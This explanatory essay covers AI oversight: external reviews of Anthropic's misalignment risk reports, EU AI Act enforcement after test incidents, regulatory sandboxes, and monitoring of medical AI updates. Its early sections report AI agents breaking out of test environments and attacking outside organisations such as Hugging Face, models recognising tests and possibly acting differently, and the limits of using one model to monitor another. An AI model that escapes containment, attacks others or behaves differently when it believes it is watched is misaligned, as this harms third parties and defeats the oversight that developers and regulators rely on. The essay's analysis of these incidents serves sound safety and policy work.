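A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, because it might do things in a scenario it thinks is fictional that it wouldn't do to real people. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. It can't yet say when its agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed the scenario was invented.

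### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 186-page report considers three dangers: automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend.

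On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It acknowledges that this case is weaker if the models are better at acting covertly than it believes, if their abilities change suddenly with scale, or if they recognise tests more often than it thinks, all of which it considers possible.

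METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

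Limited capability is a good reason to think that a model is safe today, but not that the next one will be. Similarly, nobody needs to know much about the driver of a car that can't go faster than 20 km/h, but they would if the same driver had a faster engine.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

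METR had reached a similar conclusion in May about a different danger, that a model could automate research. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any field of research, and most of this evidence came after the model's release.

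By November, METR had much better access but was less reassured. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That may be a sound reason, but it means the public can't check much of METR's reasoning.

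### Harm before release

A model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three outside organisations during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The agents in the AISI incident didn't have to break out, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

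In Anthropic's cases, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August, at least three months after releasing Opus 4.6. The test had produced evidence of a serious problem that nobody noticed for seven months.

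Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, more than people could have read. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the company found no further cases as severe. But a model that reviews transcripts from related models may have the same blind spots as those models. The same concern applies to the language model that graded the AI scribe's notes in the Airlock.

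Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. In its August report, Anthropic argues that misalignment is more likely to lead to catastrophe through its own use of its models than through customers' use. A test just before release comes too late to address that risk. METR therefore ran a pilot in February and March 2026 that examined the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR has since concluded that periodic assessments of a whole company look more promising than testing each model at release.

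OpenAI has moved its checks earlier too. Its May *Frontier Governance Framework* covered released models, and internal use only in some cases. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced safety requirements for development that vary with the level of risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

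In November, OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a staged process in which a model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staged reviews are a clear improvement on a single check at launch, because the staff who use a model first are also exposed to its faults. But OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, and if the evidence behind them is as thin as METR found Anthropic's to be, holding them earlier won't fix that.

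Stricter containment also makes tests less realistic. Many customers will connect their agents to the internet, so a test without it leaves out part of what those agents will do. AISI used to allow open internet access in its cyber tests for this reason, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer does so by default. AISI is building finer controls on what agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Testers could also build imitation websites, though a model might recognise that it is being tested. Simulators for driverless cars involve a similar compromise, but a simulated car, unlike an agent with internet access, can't cause harm outside the test.

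### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The European Commission now has to decide whether the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release still holds when a model under test breaks into someone else's systems. In October its AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the requests as a first test of the law. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office's requests to developers of the most advanced models cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

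Some lawyers think the Commission is overreaching. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could act if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the OpenAI incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

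The Commission's comparison makes sense as policy, since a break-in harms its victims whether or not the model responsible was on the market. It is harder to defend as a reading of the text. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but that term fits a planned trial in a clinic better than an accident during a security test. The Commission could instead argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter described the possible case to Bloomberg in those terms.

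A broad reading of the AI Act could also affect people who don't work on frontier models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may already be liable under the Act when they publish code and models with their papers on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face. If the Commission narrows the research exemption for large companies, it will have to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to doctoral students who publish their work this way.

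Victims don't depend on the AI Act alone. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. In Europe, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, and that the companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Even if the Commission's reading prevails, companies would not be held responsible for missing a fault in a test unless the test escaped containment and caused damage.

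## Who has the staff, money and incentive to test properly?

The law rarely punishes a company for missing a fault in a test, so finding faults depends on someone having the time, money and incentive to look. For most high-risk systems in the EU, the officials who could look work for national authorities, few of which have opened a sandbox.

### How many EU sandboxes are running?

According to Ahern, Spain was the only member state running a sandbox of the kind the AI Act requires in mid-2025. Five countries were building theirs, four had announced their intentions, and 16 had published no detailed plan. Ahern's lists omit Greece. The Regulatory Review still counted one working sandbox in May 2026, and Spain's first group of companies finished the following month. Other countries may have opened sandboxes since then, but they have until August 2027 to do so.

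A looser definition gives a much larger number. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), a think tank report, counts 19 AI sandboxes in 14 EU countries as of July 2026, excluding those that span several countries. The count includes schemes that test AI alongside other technologies, and some that don't call themselves sandboxes.

| Position in mid-2025 (Ahern) | Countries | Countries with an AI sandbox on the wider definition, July 2026 (Datasphere Initiative) |
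|---|---|---|
| Running | Spain | Spain |
| Being built | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Finland, Lithuania |
| Intention declared | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands | Czechia, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plan | Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Sweden, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Sweden |

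Whether a country counts as having an AI sandbox depends on the definition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) called the Danish sandbox operational a month before Ahern's data put Denmark among the 16 countries without a plan. According to *Unlocking Innovation*, an article on HealthManagement.org, the Danish scheme concentrates on data protection and its operators plan to add the AI Act later. Germany's Federal Network Agency lists a pilot project that simulates a sandbox. Officials can learn a lot from such schemes, but a sandbox that advises on privacy law needn't check whether hiring software ranks older applicants unfairly.

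### What testing costs

Few authorities publish what their sandboxes cost, but the UK has published funding figures for its AI Airlock. The government has given it £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, or £3.6 million in all, according to the MHRA. If the next phase takes seven products a year, as the last one did, that comes to about £170,000 per product, not counting what the companies spend. The announcement doesn't give staff numbers. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the annual funding would pay for 12 and leave nothing for data or laboratory work.

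Independent testing could quickly use up the Airlock's budget. Checking 30,000 AI-written notes would take 5,000 hours. At £60 an hour, that would cost £300,000 for one product, a quarter of the Airlock's annual funding.

EU sandboxes have to rely on "national or other funds", according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network. The budget of the EU's four testing facilities averages about €44 million a year over five years. So the authorities that can stop a dangerous project depend mostly on what their own governments can spare, while the testing facilities, which have no such power, have a common EU budget.

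Money also helps only if there are people to hire. Spain's 12 systems included tools for credit scoring, facial recognition, transcribing emergency calls and spotting trouble in crowds. Few offices employ anyone who understands all of these. Ahern notes that offices also need experts in safety, ethics and fundamental rights, and good relations with regulators in related fields.

The CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), which collects the views of researchers, officials and sandbox operators, describes a paradox in which politicians ask for "less state" while relying on schemes that only a well-staffed state can run. The Brussels Times reports that member states agreed on 4 December to a recommendation to keep administrative burdens low for both authorities and innovators. This is reasonable when it means removing duplicate forms, but one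 of the easiest ways to reduce the burden is to test less.

### What share of the market can a sandbox examine?

The AI Act requires authorities to keep up with demand for sandbox places. Spain's call for applications was open for about five weeks, and 32 of the 44 applicants didn't get in.

Demand from applicants is only part of the market. Nobody knows how many high-risk systems will be on sale in the EU once the rules apply, so any estimate of the share that sandboxes can examine has to assume a number. Suppose there are 10,000, or about 370 per country. Spain took 12 systems through in roughly 14 months, which is about ten a year. If all 27 countries matched that and gave every place to a high-risk system:

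share examined each year = (27 × 10) ÷ 10,000 = 2.7%

At that rate, examining each of the 10,000 systems once would take 37 years, and by then few would still exist in the form officials examined. If the market had 1,000 systems, sandboxes could examine 27% of them in a year, and if it had 50,000, about 0.5%. They could examine half the market in a year only if it had 540 systems or fewer. At the Airlock's cost per product, putting all 10,000 systems through a sandbox would take about £1.7 billion.

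Large countries could run bigger sandboxes than Spain's, and officials would get faster with practice. But even with four times as many places, nine in ten of the assumed 10,000 systems would go unexamined each year.

The systems that enter sandboxes are also unlikely to be typical, because their makers chose to apply. Ahern suggests several reasons a firm might not. It may worry about showing its algorithms to officials who also deal with its competitors, or suspect that officials won't like what they find. If officials suspend its test, they have to tell the EU's AI Office. Ahern also reports anecdotal evidence from legal advisers that large firms feel they can manage without a sandbox. Small firms also get priority for places, so the products with the most users may be among the least likely to be tested in one.

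The authority then makes its own selection. Spain gave innovation or technical complexity 20% of the marks and sought a wide range of uses. That range is sensible for learning about the law, but it leaves only one or two systems of each kind. Even if both recruitment tools in Spain's group had been excellent, that would have been little evidence about the recruitment tools outside it.

Regulators could estimate the failure rate among high-risk systems on the market to within about six percentage points by testing 270 of them chosen at random. They couldn't get that estimate from 270 volunteers, however careful the testing. But a random sample would include companies that would rather not take part, so market inspectors would have to do the testing.

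### Choosing the most lenient authority

Ahern, Marcelin, and Longo and colleagues all warn that once several sandboxes are open, a company might apply to the one with the least scrutiny. For the AI Act this is still only a predicted risk, because companies can't choose between sandboxes while only one is open.

The prediction is plausible because governments have a motive too. Ahern writes that countries want early sandboxes partly to attract AI businesses and give their own firms a head start. Under Article 58 of the Act, sandbox participation is meant to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. This spares honest companies from repeating the process in every country, but an exit report that was easy to get in one country would also count in the other 26.

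A lenient sandbox authority can offer firms only so much, since it cannot waive the AI Act or approve a product for sale. Firms may also choose an authority for better reasons. A start-up that makes medical software might go abroad because the officials there understand medical software, and some competition between authorities could make all of them more helpful. To tell whether firms are seeking leniency or expertise, one could compare how often each sandbox suspends a test or requires a change, after allowing for the kinds of products it takes.

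### Officials who advise and punish

Allen worries about capture, in which officials who advise a firm for months come to see its risks as the firm does. This concern is especially strong where one agency both advises and fines companies. Ahern describes Spain's AESIA as a single powerful supervisor with a built-in sandbox, and since August 2025 it has also been able to impose fines of up to €35 million, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). An official there might hesitate to punish a company for following the agency's own advice. The company might also be reluctant to show the agency a fault, because it is protected from fines only if it keeps to the plan in good faith.

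The closest evidence of capture is still the study of Canadian crypto regulators, and nobody has shown capture in an AI sandbox. The British record is mixed. When the MHRA announced its new funding in April 2026, it quoted the chief executive of TORTUS AI praising the programme before it had published the results for that company's scribe. The regulator and the company both gained from the publicity. But the MHRA later reported that one safeguard had no significant effect in real consultations, a finding that a captured regulator would probably have left out.

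The way governments judge their sandboxes also affects the incentive to test properly. If an office must report how many companies completed the programme and reached the market, its staff gain nothing by finding a fault that ends a project. In the CybeRights Center note, contributors argue that a sandbox with only success stories isn't working properly, and they want authorities to publish failures and set criteria for success at the start.

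The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, recommends separating the staff who supervise the market from those who support innovation. This would make each group's job clearer, but small countries would have to find two sets of experts when they already struggle to find one. Separation could also keep supervisors from hearing about a danger that support staff discover. The CybeRights note describes a company that arrives at a sandbox with a system trained on unlawfully collected data, and insists that taking part shouldn't shield the company from the consequences. Separate teams would therefore need a rule on what support staff must report to supervisors.

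### Tests that the company runs

Sandboxes already normally rely on companies' own tests. In the AI Airlock, the companies ran every test, and in Utah, the physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals worked for Doctronic. Hardly anyone has repeated the tests independently, so it is unknown whether relying on companies has made any sandbox product look safer than it was.

A company can get a flattering result without cheating. Its engineers know which recordings the product handles well, and they decide what counts as an error and when to stop testing. They also tend to look harder for a mistake in the test when the product fails than when it passes.

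Paying someone else to do the testing doesn't necessarily help. Ahern mentions private firms that sell sandboxes as a service and spare developers the scrutiny of a regulator. A developer who is unhappy with the findings can hire a different firm next time.

Spot checks are much cheaper than repeating the whole test. Suppose a company has scored 5% of its notes wrongly. If an official picks 60 at random and an independent clinician rescores them, the clinician has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At ten minutes a note, that takes ten hours and costs £600 at the rate assumed earlier. The official has to choose the notes after the company has handed in its scores, or the company could take special care over those 60. Officials can't tell from a spot check whether the company left difficult consultations out of the test, so they also need a say in which cases it includes.

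### Participation as a badge

A small company may value having been in a sandbox more than anything it learned there. The Datasphere Initiative reports that taking part is becoming "almost like a 'badge of honor'", which helps a company compete for customers and show that it is responsible. CybeRights Center contributors worry about well-resourced firms that apply to get something close to an official endorsement.

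Some evidence, such as investors' early response to firms that entered the FCA's sandbox, suggests that outsiders treat entry as an endorsement. Promotional figures can add to this effect. The Future of Life Institute repeats a claim that firms that completed the FCA's sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Cornelli and colleagues, who compared firms more carefully, put the gain from entering at about 15%. Most of the difference between those figures is probably because the sandbox admitted firms that were already more likely to attract investment.

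Authorities can themselves blur the line between sandbox participation and certification. Luxembourg's planned sandbox won't certify products, but according to a statement that Ahern quotes, it will provide "an assurance of compliance". A hospital manager comparing two products may miss a difference that would be obvious to a lawyer.

No one seems to have measured whether mentioning a sandbox misleads buyers, though it wouldn't be hard. Researchers could give hospital managers descriptions of an AI scribe that are identical except that half mention a sandbox, then ask how often they would expect the scribe to make a dangerous mistake. If the two groups gave different answers, the mention would be changing managers' expectations without any test result to justify the change.

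### What the remedies would cost

Common EU rules are the usual answer to forum shopping, and they cost less than staff. If every authority had to admit, supervise and report in the same way, companies would gain less by choosing between them. But the Commission's draft rules mostly standardise procedure, so two authorities could fully comply while one asks for 3,000 test cases and the other for 30. To prevent this, the rules would have to set minimum evidence for each type of claim, which is slow technical work that the standards bodies haven't finished either.

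An EU-level sandbox would remove the choice of authority for the systems it covers. The Commission intended the AI Office to run one from 2028, but only for some kinds of systems, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Free entry for small firms makes rich companies less dominant among participants. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that the draft rules let authorities recover their costs from larger firms. But staff time is the larger expense, and free entry does little to reduce it. One participant told the Datasphere Initiative that a sandbox can't be a "side hustle" and needs a dedicated team. In a company of twenty, one person working on it half-time is 2.5% of the workforce. Ahern also suggests requiring participants to take out insurance for the people they might harm, which would protect the public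 well but add to small firms' costs unless the state paid the premium. Each free place also costs the authority money, so a more popular sandbox needs more government funding.

Sharing experts would save money. If each of the 27 authorities needs a medical imaging specialist for a tenth of the year, hiring separately takes 27 people, while a shared team of three could do the same work as long as the projects didn't all come at once. The amended Article 57, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a country meet its obligation by joining an existing sandbox if that gives it equivalent coverage.

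Governments have been slow to work together on AI sandboxes. In mid-2025 Ahern saw no sign of any joint AI sandbox and found few encouraging precedents in finance. There has been some cooperation since. An EU project called EUSAiR ran pilots for developers and regulators from October 2025 to April 2026, according to Futurium. In September 2026 AESIA received officials from Poland and Lithuania to advise them on applying the AI Act, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). Shared specialists would still need local colleagues who know each country's language and employment law, and countries that rely on the same team will all miss the problems it misses.

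The most direct way to deal with the problem of company-run tests would be for the authority to choose and pay an independent laboratory. If a modest independent test cost £50,000, testing seven products a year would cost £350,000, or 29% of the Airlock's budget. The authority could charge the companies instead, but then it would depend on fees from the firms it has to judge, and small firms would need an exemption. A laboratory that also sells its services to developers might still be reluctant to upset them. The authority could reduce that pressure by assigning laboratories at random from an approved list.

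Publishing exit reports would help buyers look beyond a company's participation in a sandbox. CybeRights Center contributors propose two versions, a confidential one with the technical details and a public one explaining which risks the project found and how the company dealt with them. Writing the public version takes staff time, and some companies would not join a sandbox if publication were compulsory. Spain promised participants permanent confidentiality for their business secrets, presumably because they had asked for it or might ask.

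A narrower rule might keep those companies in the sandbox. Participants could keep their reports private, but a company that mentioned the sandbox in its advertising would have to publish a standard page stating the version tested, the safety claim, the number of cases, the number of failures, and who ran the test. A company could avoid publishing a poor result by not mentioning the sandbox in its advertising, but a hospital could still ask for the report before buying the product.

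## What has to follow a sandbox for its findings to keep their value?

The results of a sandbox or laboratory test apply to the version tested. Makers fix faults and add features, so a year later customers are probably using a different version. A company that builds on someone else's language model can't always keep the tested version, because suppliers update and retire their models.

An update can also introduce a fault into a system already in use. Waymo's robotaxis began passing stopped school buses after a software update, so no test of an earlier version could have revealed the problem.

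Much smaller changes can matter too. NHS England added a few sentences to the instructions for Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising hospital notes, while keeping the model and the notes the same. Telling the model that it was a senior consultant made its summaries significantly more complete, and telling it that it was an administrative assistant made them more readable.

The risk can also change even if the software stays the same. If doctors catch nine in ten of an AI scribe's dangerous errors and a clinic stops asking them to check, ten times as many of those errors will get through. New users can also change the risk. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records that delegates thought a product would probably need reassessment if it moved from adults to children, and saw a move from professionals to the general public as significant.

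### Agreeing on updates in advance

If regulators reassessed a product after every change, known faults would go unfixed while the maker waited for reassessment. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to avoid this delay by having the maker and the assessor agree beforehand which updates the maker may carry out and what evidence each one needs.

The idea came from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026). The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. A manufacturer can make the updates its plan covers without applying again each time, but some changes still require a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

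Draft regulations that the MHRA published on 8 May 2026 would introduce PCCPs for medical software in Britain too, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. But the MHRA notes that the provisions cover only products that an independent Approved Body oversees, which excludes Class I devices and general diagnostic tests. All three products that the AI Airlock measured in its second phase would therefore be ineligible for PCCPs under their current classification. That could change, because the same draft updates the classification rules, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026).

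### How Safe Summarisation's plan works

Safe Summarisation has the most detailed plan of those three products. The tool copies relevant quotations from the notes of a hospital stay and turns them into a draft summary, which a clinician accepts, edits or rewrites. NHS England's plan, described in the MHRA's collection of case studies, allows changes to the underlying model, the prompts, the reference material and the monitoring. The team tried out the plan by replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a newer language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

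The plan permits such a swap if the old model has a technical fault, if its supplier reduces support, or if a newer model performs better. The team first compared the two models' designs to predict what might change. The newer model refuses fewer requests, for example, so it might extract passages about overdoses or self-harm that the old one had left out, and the team marked this for extra tests.

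Next, the team ran the new version on two weeks of synthetic notes. Another language model graded the summaries on measures such as groundedness (whether the notes support the summary), completeness, conciseness and readability. For each measure, the team compared the old and new scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

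Here *F*(*x*) is the share of summaries that score *x* or lower. If *D* is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the update has changed the summaries.

NHS England had set its criteria beforehand: no measure should get significantly worse, groundedness and completeness should improve, and a brief clinical review should find no safety concerns. In the test, completeness and conciseness improved, but readability got significantly worse and groundedness didn't change significantly. On a strict reading, the new model failed two of the criteria.

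One of them may have been impossible to meet. When the team ran the same set of notes 500 times, groundedness stayed at the maximum score of 1.0, so it could not improve. Readability seems to have fallen because the newer model packed more information into each summary. NHS England concluded that people still have to judge what a change in the scores means. That is reasonable, but it lets a team that wants an update explain away a failed test. The plan would be stronger if it stated which failures rule out an update regardless of the explanation.

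The same measures are meant to stay in use after release. Worsening scores can trigger one of the permitted changes. The proposed change must then pass checks on those measures, and the MHRA reports that a change that misses its thresholds is blocked. Once the update is live, the scores show whether it worked. Templeman-Coleman argues that this turns monitoring from a reactive tool into an active control.

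Under this arrangement, a fault the measures can't detect will get past both the monitoring and the check on updates. NHS England found such a fault when it introduced a disease the model had never encountered halfway through four weeks of synthetic notes. The scores didn't change, because the model could infer the meaning from the surrounding text and the model grading it had no more information about the disease. Completeness fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other clues from the notes. NHS England now thinks that watching for unexpected inputs and acting quickly on users' feedback would work better for this kind of change.

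The team also developed a check for missing information. Clinicians helped write 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software compares the answers. If an allergy appears in the notes but not in the summary, that question scores zero. In a related project, the team counted the changes clinicians made to each draft, and this measure detected a change of model that had made the drafts worse.

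All four weeks of notes were synthetic, and no clinicians used the tool under time pressure. NHS England calls the framework plausible rather than proven in live conditions.

### Small changes that add up

A product can deteriorate even if every update passes its test. Suppose each update raises the error rate by 10%, too little for a modest test to detect. After ten updates, the rate will be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the original. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop wanted plans to track such cumulative changes. The simplest way is to compare each new version with both the previous version and the one tested in the sandbox.

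Limits that are too wide can permit the same decline in one step. The screening model in Eye2Gene, the eye disease tool, was 93% accurate. Its developers proposed a plan that would allow accuracy anywhere from 70% to 98%, so errors could rise from 7% to 30% of cases and the model would still be within the plan's limits. The workshop found that the plan needed substantially more detail.

Delegates also thought switching to a different version of a foundation model would usually be too big a change for a PCCP. If regulators agree, NHS England's plan couldn't cover the swap the team tested.

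### What a staged release adds

A company leaving a sandbox could sell its AI scribe to every clinic at once, or start with a few and expand only if the results are good. Suppose it goes to 10 clinics, then 100, then 1,000, and the scribe has a fault that injures one patient in 10,000. If nobody halts the release, the numbers work out as follows:

| Stage | New consultations | Total so far | Average injuries so far | Chance of at least one report if people report every injury | Chance if they report one injury in ten |
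|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 250 | 250 | 0.025 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 clinics | 2,750 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 3% |
| 100 clinics | 27,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 clinics | 270,000 | 300,000 | 30 | almost 100% | 95% |

Each stage adds roughly ten times as many cases as all the earlier ones combined, so if no failures are reported, the estimated upper limit on the failure rate falls about tenfold. But this depends on people recognising and reporting injuries. If they report only one in ten, the company needs ten times as many consultations for the same chance of hearing about the fault.

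On average, ten patients will then have been injured by the time the first report arrives. This is true whatever the failure rate, because a rarer fault takes longer to injure ten people. If people reported half of the injuries, the average would fall to two.

Staging mainly limits the harm that happens after the first report. Suppose each clinic has 25 consultations a day and the company takes 30 days to investigate and switch the scribe off. In that time, the fault would injure an average of 75 more patients if 1,000 clinics were using the scribe, but fewer than one if only 10 were.

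Before each stage, the company should decide which results would make it expand or stop. Injuries are too rare to be the only signal, so it could also audit a random sample of notes. For example, if it considers serious errors acceptable in 1% of notes but unacceptable in 3%, it could check 500 notes and stop if ten or more contain serious errors. It would then wrongly stop an acceptable scribe about 3% of the time and wrongly expand an unacceptable one about 7% of the time. Utah's prescription pilot also expands in phases, but it has no published thresholds like these.

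Britain may adopt staged release for medical AI. In September 2026, a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare proposed "L-plate" authorisations, named after the plates that learner drivers display (*Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*). Products would go first to healthcare providers that are ready for AI, with extra precautions, while the maker collects evidence for full authorisation, according to the health technology news site HTN. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), but it still has to put them into practice.

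### Hearing about failures and acting on them

In post-market monitoring, the maker systematically collects evidence about its product after release. Incident reporting relies on patients and staff to notice problems and report them. In the UK, they can report suspected problems with medicines and medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that incidents are under-reported and that awareness of the scheme is low. It also reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence didn't think the current rules were sufficient.

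AI scribes make under-reporting more likely, because a wrong sentence in a patient's record looks like the doctor's own mistake. Even with complete reports, nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people used the product. Twenty reports would be alarming if they came from 1,000 consultations, but might not be if they came from a million. Random audits can estimate the failure rate and find errors that nobody noticed at the time.

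The MHRA points out that the surveillance rules assume a product's performance changes in distinct, detectable steps, such as an incident. An AI system may get worse gradually, with no single failure bad enough for anyone to report. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* says the third Airlock phase will focus on surveillance and oversight throughout a product's life.

Someone also has to be able to stop the product. A company can often restore an earlier version of software much faster than it could replace a faulty implant, provided it has kept that version and the supplier still runs the underlying model. Going back to working without AI may be harder, and delegates at the workshop warned that it could be unrealistic once staffing and routines have adapted. A hospital that relies on a scribe should therefore regularly practise working without it.

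Regulators need the power to order a product's withdrawal, because a company that disputes the evidence may refuse to withdraw it. The commission recommended stronger enforcement powers. Such an order would also be easier to give early in a staged release, when a few clinics would have to change their plans instead of a thousand.

### Harm that monitoring finds too late

If a company can monitor its product closely and fix it quickly, it is probably reasonable to test less beforehand for a fault like misspelling patients' names. Someone can correct the record, and the company can repair the software.

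That reasoning fails when the harm is irreversible. Monitoring can reveal that a driverless car doesn't stop for children only after it has failed to stop for one. Test engineers can use a dummy instead and repeat the test until the car stops reliably.

Monitors may never learn of hidden harm, as with unfair rankings by hiring software or the Eye2Gene predictions that genetic tests can't confirm. Testers can partly make up for this before release by using cases with known answers, such as pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

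A staged release can end before a delayed harm appears. In the example above, each stage after the sandbox takes about 11 days. If software for skin lesions wrongly reassured one patient a week, and the missed cancers took a year to come to light, about 52 people would have been wrongly reassured before the first case appeared. The company would have to make each stage last as long as the harm takes to show, or use an earlier sign, such as a specialist's review of a random sample of the lesions that the software had cleared.

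### How far the comparison with medicines holds

Medicines go through trials before approval and surveillance afterwards for much the same statistical reason. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing it. Regulators accept this risk because surveillance may find the side effect later, but they still require the trials.

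A sandbox is a weaker first step than a large drug trial. Late-stage trials usually compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who don't, on outcomes the researchers chose in advance. A drug that fails such a trial may never go on sale. Most sandboxes have no comparison group and don't determine which products may go on sale.

The comparison also fails when the software changes. A tablet sold next year should contain the same active ingredient as the one in the trial, so each year of use adds evidence about the same drug. But each update to an AI scribe makes part of the earlier evidence outdated, and a bad update can reach every clinic on the same day.

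Software has some advantages over drugs, though. A company can run the old and new versions of a scribe on the same consultation, as TORTUS AI did with its safeguards, whereas the effects of two drugs can't be separated if a patient takes both for the same illness. The company can also record every output. A regulator could therefore require a direct comparison before each major update, which would be far cheaper than a new drug trial.

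### Should a sandbox be judged only as part of a system?

Defenders of sandboxes argue that critics expect too much of them, since a sandbox finds some faults early, a staged release finds others, and monitoring catches the rest. The MHRA similarly recommends a "lifecycle approach" in which monitoring complements the evidence collected before release.

No single stage has to catch every serious fault. If a sandbox misses half of them and monitoring misses half of those, only a quarter go undetected. But this assumes that monitoring can catch faults the sandbox missed. If both rely on the same measures, they may miss the same faults, and half could go undetected. The unknown disease in Safe Summarisation would have been missed this way.

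The other stages also have to be in place. In Britain, the rules for PCCPs were still a draft in the summer of 2026 and left out Class I devices. Staged authorisation is only a recommendation, though the government has accepted it, and people under-report incidents. In the EU, the requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A product that leaves a sandbox today may therefore enter a system with several parts missing, which makes the sandbox's own limits matter more.

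It is fair to judge a sandbox as one part of a system only if its supporters can name the other parts and show that they work for the product in question. It is also fair to ask what information the sandbox passes on to those parts. For example, an exit report would be much more useful to a hospital if it listed the assumptions that nobody could check, set the error rate at which the hospital should stop using the product, and stated which changes would make the results out of date.
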